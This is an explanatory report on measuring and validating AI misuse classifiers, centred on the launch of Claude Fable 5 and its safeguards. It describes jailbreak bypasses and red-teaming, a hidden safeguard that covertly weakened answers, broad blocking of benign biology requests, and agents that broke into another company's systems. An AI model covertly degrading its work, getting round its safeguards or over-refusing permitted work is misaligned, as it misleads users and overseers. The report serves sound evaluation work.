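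The first two systems were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but their refusal rates on live traffic were 27% and 62% lower. For a provider worried about refusing benign users, overestimating live refusals is safer than underestimating them. But although both systems refused the same share of WildChat, one refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the other. On 10 million queries a day, one would refuse 7,300 and the other 3,800. A WildChat refusal rate is useful for choosing a starting threshold, but it was a poor guide to how these systems would compare in production.

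The gap has several possible causes. WildChat's users chose a free research service and may have tested its limits more often than paying customers. The two systems also ran at different times and may have guarded different models. The live rate may also be lower because the classifier missed more misuse in production, and the flag rate alone is not enough to rule this out.

The live figures may not be fully comparable with each other either. In the notes on their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues say the figures come from the first week after each system's deployment, but elsewhere they describe the 0.05% as the result of the month-long shadow run. When a live system refuses a query, the user may rephrase it and the system may refuse again, which adds to the count. In a shadow run the conversation continues, and one misread passage can cause a flag on every later turn. Counting the first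 flag in each conversation, alongside the total, would make live and shadow rates easier to compare.

### Why 0.38% and 0.05% measure different things

Anthropic calculates that refusals fell by 87% from its original classifiers, whose published figure was 0.38%. The two numbers come from very different measurements:

| | 2025 result | Shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
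| What it counts | Refusals added to the model's own | All queries the system would have refused |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | A month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Target | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The change of unit makes the improvement look larger. A conversation with five queries has five chances of being flagged, so a rate of 0.05% per query could be as high as about 0.25% per conversation. The true figure would be lower if, as is usual, flags cluster in the same conversations.

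The change of target makes the improvement look smaller. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to all four kinds of weapons, they reported a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone. The 0.38 points also exclude conversations that both the classifier and the model would have refused, while the 0.05% includes such queries.

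Some of the fall probably came from stricter limits on refusals. The 2025 thresholds allowed refusals of up to 5% of single-turn WildChat queries, while the next systems could refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat. A developer can reduce refusals this way without improving the classifier, but it will then miss more attacks.

The 2025 figure is also imprecise because it is based on about 19 conversations. If we treat the 19 as a count of independent events, the 95% interval is about 0.23% to 0.59%. Anthropic's 2025 summary described the increase in refusals as not statistically significant.

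A fairer comparison uses the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. The production system's 0.05% is about 32% lower than that, not 87%. That rate is higher than the cascade's 0.036%, but the production system uses about an eighth as much computing. Anthropic had already claimed in its Sonnet 4.5 announcement that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers and twofold since Claude Opus 4. Those ratios match falls from 0.38% to 0.038% and from 0.073% to 0.038%, so the company may have been counting every refusal as a false positive.

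### A false alarm on the first run, then 26 quiet days

Anthropic published only the totals from its shadow run. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a much smaller study, describes the procedure more fully, including the mistakes. Wu tested a detector on a single live system of AI agents. The detector looks for fabricated output, such as a convincing but false news analysis that a language model wrote from an internal error message. Testing it silently raises problems similar to those of silently testing a classifier of user intent.

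In offline tests, the detector caught all six known failures and flagged none of four sound texts. With only four texts, that result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 53%. On the detector's first live run, its rule against repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources used legitimately, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, repeated the offline tests with the same results, and then started the official shadow period, which ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, and produced no alarms.

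The 26 quiet days are reasonable evidence that Wu had fixed the false alarm, but very weak evidence that the detector works, because a detector that catches nothing is also quiet. Suppose the system produces one detectable failure every 26 days on average, and failures occur independently. A perfect detector would then have about a 37% chance of staying silent for the whole period, while a useless one would certainly stay silent, so silence can never be evidence for the better detector. If five failures were expected in that time, a perfect detector would have less than a 1% chance of staying silent, and the silence would suggest that something was broken.

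There was also direct evidence of poor detection. Wu had set aside four fabricated texts of kinds that the detector's fixed rules didn't cover, and the rules missed all four. In a second stage, a language model checks suspicious texts, but it normally reads only those the rules have flagged.

Wu wrote the pass criteria before looking at the shadow data. They required that no recurring false alarm remained unfixed, that quiet days cost almost nothing, and that the detector had either made one confirmed catch or completed a period without alarms. Wu argues that a detector that raises no alarms can pass without a live catch because it adds no noise, and because waiting indefinitely for a catch would also be a bias. That is sensible for a tool that alerts an operator and can be switched off with one setting. A provider that relies on a classifier to stop weapons misuse should also require it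 to catch planted cases.

Preparing to switch on the detector exposed two more faults. The program that launched it never loaded the setting that would activate it, so it would have stayed in shadow mode while everyone believed it was active. The detector's test suite had also been writing fake failures into the live records, about three a day for roughly two months. On the first active day, an audit found that the detector added its verdicts too late to affect the system's quality scores, although according to the reports they did. Sending one planted failure through the whole system after activation could have revealed this.

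The detector again raised no alarms over 12 recorded days of active use, so Wu reported its precision as undefined rather than 100%.

### What a silent run cannot measure

A shadow run can't show how users would react to the classifier's decisions, because they never see them. It can show how many security workers would have lost an answer, but not how many would have rephrased, appealed, applied for verified access or moved to another provider. It also can't measure how well a fallback works, because no user has received one. Testers could generate the weaker model's answers separately and have experts compare them, but they still wouldn't know whether the user could have finished the job.

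People seeking prohibited help don't react to a shadow run either, because it gives them no new reason to disguise their requests. Once the classifier starts blocking them, they can try other wordings until one works, as the red-teamers did. Recall is therefore likely to be higher in shadow mode than a few weeks after launch, and the flag rate may fall after launch because attackers have found wordings that the classifier misses.

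A silent run leaves the amount of missed misuse uncertain, even for the period it covers. Reviewers can label a sample of unflagged conversations, but when misuse is as rare as in the example service, a sample of realistic size can't rule out thousands of missed cases. Planted cases reduce this uncertainty only for attacks that resemble them.

### Staged rollout

The next step is to let the classifier act in a limited way and measure what changes. A provider can limit the share of users affected, the severity of the action, or the range of scores that trigger it. For example, the provider might start by sending only the highest-scoring requests from 1% of accounts to a fallback model, then extend the test if the results meet criteria written in advance.

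The 1% should be a random sample of accounts, so that the provider can compare them with the rest. Assigning individual queries at random would let a user get past the classifier by sending the same request again. On the example service, 1% of accounts would produce about 50 false flags a day if they were typical of all users, which is enough to reveal a common fault within days. But these accounts would have only about one prohibited conversation a day, so the trial would provide almost no evidence about recall.

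*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that judges whether accounts on the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu are risky. The classifier was placed behind an existing system. It escalated or released an account only when it was very confident that the account was risky or benign, and left the rest to the existing rules. On traffic from hundreds of thousands of users, it automatically escalated about 10% of the existing system's hits. It also released a number of good accounts equal to about 20% of that system's original false positives.

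The platform then adapted the classifier to review frozen accounts, and wrongful penalties fell by about 70%. To find out how users responded, Wu, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned accounts to the new system or the old policy over the same period. The share of users active each week was higher under the new system, a relative increase between the high single digits and low double digits in percent. A shadow run could not have measured this effect, because accounts would have stayed frozen in both groups.

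However, activity is an incomplete measure of success, because a fraudster whose account is released also becomes more active. A policy that froze nobody could therefore do well on the same test. The published results leave out the exact thresholds, the number of accounts in each group and the confidence intervals. A provider running a similar trial for misuse should measure completed tasks, appeals and confirmed harm as well as activity.

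Staging also creates a safety risk when the classifier fills a gap in protection. Accounts outside the trial remain unprotected, and an attacker can open several accounts to find one. For the most dangerous biological requests, a provider may do better to cover every account from the start and begin with a mild action, such as fallback, so that mistakes do less harm. Anthropic used fallback with Sonnet 4.5, letting users continue with the older Sonnet 4 when the classifiers interrupted a conversation. If the new classifier replaces an existing one, the old classifier can keep protecting the remaining accounts during the trial, and the provider can return everyone to it if the new one fails.

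## How the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 fared after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers that acted on every account from the first day. A flag usually led to fallback. The launch is the best-documented public case of such classifiers in use, although nearly all the figures come from Anthropic and few have a published sample size.

### The launch on 9 June

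Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of security partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. For the general release, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice.

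Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This per-session flag rate includes correct flags and intended blocks as well as mistakes. It also doesn't show which users were flagged. If 4% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, biologists would never get a biology answer from Fable, and Anthropic's claim would still be true.

The evidence published at launch was stronger on attacks than on benign use. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with similar testers finding one as often as about every 330 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Another partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied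 with none of the requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. A homework question about cells has little to do with any of these, so the result could not be used to estimate how many students would be switched to the older model. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

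### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores slightly too low, and it makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a prohibited request scores 0.65 and a disguise lowers its score by 0.2. The disguised request scores 0.45, so it gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not a threshold of 0.3. The lower threshold also blocks every benign request that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. It protects only against disguises that have a small effect, and a universal jailbreak that lowers the scores of harmful requests to 0.1 would defeat either threshold.

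After the model returned in July, Anthropic published the cyber classifiers' intended behaviour for four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended result | How to interpret a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software | Block all | Correct |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users | Correct under the policy, even if the user has authorisation |
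| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction | A deliberate result of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, installing patches | Allow | A false positive |

Retraining the classifier to follow its policy more accurately might help a programmer who is wrongly denied Fable's answer while debugging. It wouldn't help a penetration tester with a signed contract, who is denied the answer because of the policy itself.

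One of the rules is very hard for a classifier to apply. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding software vulnerabilities only when other widely available models couldn't find them. Nobody knows what a scan will find until it runs, so the request alone often doesn't determine the label. The correct label can also change when another company releases a better model, so a test set labelled in July could contain wrong labels by autumn.

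### Complaints and an outside test

Complaints spread on GitHub and social media soon after the launch. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that some users triggered the safeguards with their first message. Noqta (2026) mentions an immunologist who triggered them with the word "cancer". The flags on "Hello" may have been caused by content in memory or files, since the classifiers on Anthropic's later Opus 5 read those as well as the message. Neither outlet is a strong source, and these anecdotes can't show how common the errors were.

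AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, researcher Nathan Lambert called the security and biology filters quite sensitive and frustrating, but thought Anthropic was entitled to impose them because it told users when the filters triggered.

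In an outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester sent Fable 120 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable blocked 43 of them, or 36%. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Questions blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |
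| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |

The test has no named author or date, but its method is clear enough to repeat. The tester ran each question separately through Claude Code with the same instructions and counted error messages mechanically. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the test software probably didn't cause the errors. This comparison doesn't fully rule out that Fable itself, rather than its classifiers, refused some questions. But one of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and it would be surprising if the model had refused that.

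The tester asked only the first 15 questions in each subject, once each, so the sample is small and not random, and some of the differences between subjects are uncertain. The tester stresses that Fable blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time if the true rates were equal. The difference between biology and the three control subjects is far too large to be due to chance.

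The overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. A test of mathematics alone would have produced 0%, and one of high-school biology alone 100%. Neither would estimate how often Fable blocked ordinary users, who rarely ask multiple-choice exam questions. The computer-security result is also narrow, because exam questions about security concepts don't resemble requests to scan or repair code.

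### Broad policy or classifier mistake?

Anthropic said at launch that Fable would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) confirmed that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. Under that rule, the classifier was right to block all 15 biology questions, and its mistakes were the four virology questions it let through. All the biology and virology questions it blocked would be false positives if the rule were instead against helping people make weapons.

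The outside test therefore provides good evidence that the policy affected schoolwork, but little evidence that the classifier applied the policy badly. Anthropic itself blurred this distinction by calling the expected blocks "false positives". A provider should publish both how often the classifier departs from the written rule and how many harmless requests the rule itself blocks. On the first measure alone, a classifier could score excellently while blocking every biology student, provided the rule called for those blocks.

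Anthropic defended the broad rule by arguing that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that sophisticated users can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable argument for blocking requests about virology or toxicology, but it's weaker for the giraffe question, because blocking an answer found in school textbooks protects nobody. Anthropic accepted such blocks because it didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably distinguish the two kinds of question.

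The harm to Claude app users was usually small, because Opus 4.8 could answer most school questions well. Developers on the API got a refusal unless they had turned on fallback. In the outside test, Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. The tester warned that one such error could stop a larger task shared among several agents.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic also launched Fable with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. When a classifier detected frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable kept answering but became less effective. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

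According to the original text quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or doing a small amount of additional training. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Noqta gives 0.05% of tasks, which doesn't match the original. It is unclear from the quoted estimate whether "traffic" means requests, conversations or tokens.

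The average effect was low, but the effect on a few customers could still have been large. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their traffic. The share would be lower if AI developers used Fable more than that.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and launch it quickly with very few false positives. There is some logic to this, since an attacker who sees a refusal knows to try different wording, while someone who doesn't know about the flag has less reason to change anything.

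Hiding the safeguard also made its mistakes much harder to discover. A user whose answer Fable weakened by mistake would see only a poor answer, with no visible decision to appeal. An outside tester couldn't count the interventions, and a researcher comparing models might have recorded the weakened answers as the best Fable could produce. Outsiders would have found it almost impossible to check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives.

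The critics' main objection was to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would not have resolved either objection.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but didn't estimate how many more. Willison welcomed the visible notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

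### The suspension and the July classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to the safety margin and routine defensive work.

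Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and about 300 attempts without a failure would be enough to support it. The figure doesn't show whether skilled people could find another way around the new classifier. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That endorsement is reassuring, but Anthropic's account of it includes no error rates.

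By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevented little direct harm because attackers could get the same help from other models. Under the threshold rule, such a small benefit would justify few additional false flags. Blocking the technique may still be justified, because a method that works on harmless tasks might lead an attacker to one that works on dangerous tasks. Restoring access for every user was also a large benefit, but it was unrelated to how accurately the classifier identified attackers.

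The dispute led Anthropic to propose a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The scale would improve on a count of vulnerabilities, which gives a harmless bypass the same weight as a dangerous one, but testers would have to reassess old findings as publicly available tools improve.

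### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

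The main text of the announcement doesn't give a miss rate. Anthropic said only that it had verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. Outsiders can't tell how much the update reduced protection without miss rates for the old and new versions on the same prohibited requests.

Fallbacks can drop because a classifier has improved or because it flags fewer requests of every kind, including prohibited ones. Suppose the launch classifier sent 10,000 biology requests to fallback, including all 100 that were prohibited. The invented figures below compare a better classifier with a crude alternative that ignores a random 85% of the launch classifier's flags.

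| System | Benign fallbacks | Prohibited fallbacks | Prohibited requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch classifier | 9,900 | 100 | 0 |
| Better classifier | 1,400 | 100 | 0 |
| Launch classifier with 85% of flags ignored | 1,485 | 15 | 85 |

Both alternatives reduce fallbacks by 85%, but one catches all 100 prohibited requests and the other misses 85 of them. The published percentage therefore can't show how much of the reduction came from the classifier getting better at telling prohibited requests from permitted ones. Anthropic's retraining was much more careful than ignoring flags at random, and its update probably improved the classifier.

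A tester could learn more by running both versions on the same traffic and having experts read a sample of the requests that only the old one blocked, of which there would be 8,500 in this example. If the experts read about 300 at random and found none that were prohibited, that would rule out 85 new misses. To show that there were fewer than five, they would have to read about 3,800 and again find none. They would also need an agreed policy for labelling the requests, because a request that Anthropic had decided to permit would no longer count as a miss.

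Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August announcement had applied the percentage to biology-related fallbacks in general. Both statements could be true if nearly all the fallbacks had come from elementary and medical questions. If professional research made up a substantial share of them, the reduction across all biology would have been smaller, because those requests still fell back.

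### Changes since August

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with the updated biology safeguards and new ones for cybersecurity. It said the cyber safeguards blocked "60% fewer false positives", but later in the same announcement it described the change as about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session, partly because users could now ask Fable to find vulnerabilities in source code. Interventions include correct flags as well as mistakes, so 60% fewer interventions does not necessarily mean 60% fewer false positives.

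Permitting an activity reduces interventions even if the classifier becomes no more accurate. Suppose 50 of every 100 earlier interventions concerned vulnerability scans that Fable 5.1 permits, and the new classifier intervenes in 40 of the other 50 cases. Interventions have fallen by 60% overall, but by only 20% for activities whose rules stayed the same. If Anthropic used the July classifier as the baseline, some of the improvement may also have come from reversing the extra false flags that classifier had introduced.

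Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, even though Anthropic widened the cyber safety margin because the new model was more capable. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, whereas in July Anthropic counted blocks of benign requests inside the margin as false positives. If the newer definition leaves those blocks out, a wider margin could affect more benign users without raising the reported number.

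Anthropic's benchmark results also suggest that the safeguards sometimes interrupted ordinary work. In its notes on the Fable 5.1 results, the company says that on two benchmarks, one of general computer use and one of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on tasks where the safeguards intervened. It doesn't report how many tasks this affected or whether any of them involved security or biology.

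Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. According to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards. The page gives no error rates for either classifier.

### What earlier validation could have revealed

Testing the classifiers on a few hundred exam questions, divided by subject, would have shown before launch how much schoolwork the biology policy affected. The result would probably not have surprised Anthropic's staff, since the company had chosen to block nearly all biology. But it could have given users a much clearer idea of what to expect than an average across all sessions did.

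Running the classifiers silently on traffic to an earlier model might have shown that they flagged greetings and routine debugging, as long as they didn't depend on Fable's own activations. Anthropic didn't mention such a run in its launch announcement. The company could also have tested a narrower biology classifier silently while the broad one protected the model, then had experts review the requests that only one of them flagged. It may have done something similar in the weeks before the August update, but it published no such results.

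More red-teaming might have uncovered the Amazon technique, particularly if testers had earned rewards for narrow bypasses as well as universal ones. Nobody could have predicted from classifier tests that the government would respond to the report with export controls, and a silent run couldn't have revealed the anger over the hidden safeguard. Anthropic could have learned of that objection by describing the plan to a few outside researchers before launch.

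## Deciding whether to deploy, and when to test again

Validation produces many error rates, and the provider has to turn them into one decision. The provider should set a limit for each rate before testing, then compare the rate's whole confidence interval with that limit, because a measured rate can fall below the limit by luck.

The hypothetical classifier below detects requests for help with cyberattacks, and its provider plans to refuse every request it flags. A result passes if its entire 95% interval meets the limit and fails if none of the interval does. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

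| Requirement | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) on ordinary requests | Below 0.05% | 9 of 40,000 (0.02%) | 0.01–0.04% | Pass |
| FPR on security workers' requests | Below 2% | 66 of 1,200 (5.5%) | 4.3–6.9% | Fail |
| Recall on attacks from sources kept out of training | Above 85% | 368 of 400 (92%) | 89–94% | Pass |
| Recall on attacks in long documents | Above 80% | 51 of 60 (85%) | 74–92% | Not shown |
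| Universal jailbreaks found | Fewer than one per 500 expert hours | None in 2,000 hours | At most one per 667 hours | Pass |
| Planted attacks caught in the shadow run | Above 95% | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 95.7–99.5% | Pass |

The classifier appears to pass on long documents, but 60 attacks are too few to establish that. If it kept catching 85% of attacks, about 250 would be enough. Until the provider has tested that many, it could limit the length of the documents it accepts.

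The classifier clearly fails for security workers. The average FPR doesn't show this because they send very few of the ordinary requests, at most about 0.4% if these rates are accurate.

### Options after a failed test

Suppose experts reread the 66 false flags and find that 40 were requests to check the user's own code for flaws. The classifier confuses these with requests to find flaws in other people's systems, which the policy prohibits. The provider has five options.

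The provider could narrow the target by retraining the classifier to no longer detect searches for security flaws. If that removed all 40 mistakes on those searches, the FPR for security workers would drop to 2.2%, with an interval of 1.5–3.2%. The verdict would improve only from "fail" to "not shown", and the model would help people probing someone else's systems. Giving that help may be acceptable if other available models find the same flaws.

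If the provider sent flagged requests to an older model instead of refusing them, it could reasonably tolerate more mistakes. The classifier would pass with a limit of 8% for fallback. But the provider should have set that limit before seeing the results, and the older model must be good enough to review code without giving attackers the help the classifier is meant to block.

**Adding a review.** Suppose a second model reviews the flags and clears 70% of the false ones on security workers, but also wrongly clears 5% of the attacks. The FPR for security workers falls to about 1.7% (interval 1.1–2.6%), recall on the held-out attacks to about 87% (84–90%), and the share of planted attacks caught to about 94% (89–96%). The FPR failed before the review and the other two measures passed, but all three verdicts are now "not shown".

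Delaying deployment allows time to retrain the classifier and test it again. The downside of waiting depends on whether the model is already in use without protection.

The provider could deploy with a stated exception, accepting the 5.5% for now and publishing it. The exception should state who approved it and what affected users can do. It should also expire on a fixed date, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one.

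For this classifier, fallback with a dated exception is probably the best choice. Wrongly flagged engineers would still get an answer, and the classifier would keep the recall it showed in testing. If the older model couldn't review code competently, delay would be easier to justify.

### Stronger actions and imperfect protection

The same classifier would produce far too many false positives to trigger automatic bans. On a service with 10 million benign requests a day, its measured FPR would result in about 2,250 wrongful flags daily, and banning on the first flag could remove nearly that many innocent users. Keeping wrongful bans below ten a day would require an FPR below one in a million. To show that a classifier meets that limit, a tester would need to run it on about 3 million independent benign requests without a false positive.

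Providers can instead require more evidence about an account before taking stronger action. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then bans the account. A human reviews the most serious cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities. This sequence helps only if a benign user's repeated flags don't all come from the same mistake.

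Whether an imperfect classifier is worth deploying depends on the alternative. It can be worth adding to an existing service but too weak to justify releasing a new model. Suppose an unguarded model would lead to 100 successful attacks a year, and a classifier would prevent 60 of them. If the model is already public, deploying the classifier prevents 60 attacks a year, while waiting for a better one prevents none in the meantime. If the model is unreleased, using the classifier to justify a release adds 40 attacks a year.

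A provider may accept an imperfect classifier, as Google did when it deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed this deployment, but that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They present probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures aimed at individual users.

### What published guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they expect, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, and plan regular reassessments. They then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather or assess the evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if needed. Developers still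 decide what counts as sufficient, and none of the steps includes measuring how many benign users the safeguards block.

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might choose that pass mark using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes safety cases for misuse.

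In the example by Clymer and colleagues, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes them. Red-teamers keep their accounts during this test, but the developer adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new one. A formula then converts these times into expected harm per year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts that novices make each year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with the guarded model and with no model, and the difference must stay below a limit set in advance.

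In this model, safeguards reduce risk by making an attempt take longer. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and would finish in 20 days with an unguarded AI. If getting past the safeguards adds 100 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 120 days as they would have after 20 without safeguards, and many novices would give up before then.

The developer keeps testing after launch and commits to correcting any dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so correcting the deployment within a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and the risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that the argument is hard to make when a few answers can cause serious harm. The argument therefore probably works better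 for a long weapons project than for a request for one working exploit.

The safety case contains no claim about benign users, so a classifier that refused every request could satisfy it. A provider that adopts this approach still needs separate limits on false positives.

In Europe, the main guidance is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to define acceptable risk, allow a safety margin in case attackers circumvent safeguards, and release a model only if its risk is acceptable. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The report includes at least five random samples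 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The code lets each company choose its criteria and sets no minimum recall or maximum FPR. Its introductory principles encourage ways to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but a company could follow the code and still block many biologists.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) offered draft guidance for public comment. Illinois has gone further with a law, SB 315. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

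If a framework sets no numerical limit, an auditor has little to check a classifier against. This matters beyond Illinois because new laws increasingly use companies' own frameworks to hold them accountable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 frameworks.

### Who can check a company's figures

How much an outsider can check depends on their access:

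| Figure | Who could check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Visible blocks on chosen benign questions | Anyone with an account | A fixed set of questions |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Independent red-teamers | Permission to attack, and accounts that the provider won't ban |
| Attacks stopped by the classifier alone | Independent evaluators | The same model with the classifier switched off |
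| Precision and recall on live traffic | An auditor or evaluator inside the company | Logs, plus samples of flagged and unflagged conversations |

Several organisations already test safeguards. The UK institute has examined them both before and after models were released. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, assesses biological capabilities and how well safeguards work before release, most recently for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU code asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. It also protects evaluators from retaliation if they follow its rules.

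The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, points out that developers sometimes hire outsiders mainly for extra expertise or capacity. Outside involvement doesn't always mean that someone has checked the developer's claims, so a report should explain who chose the tests, who saw the raw results and who could decide to publish them.

Checking error rates on live traffic requires much deeper access. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the first in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents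 that had broken into another company's systems, but they couldn't query the model involved.

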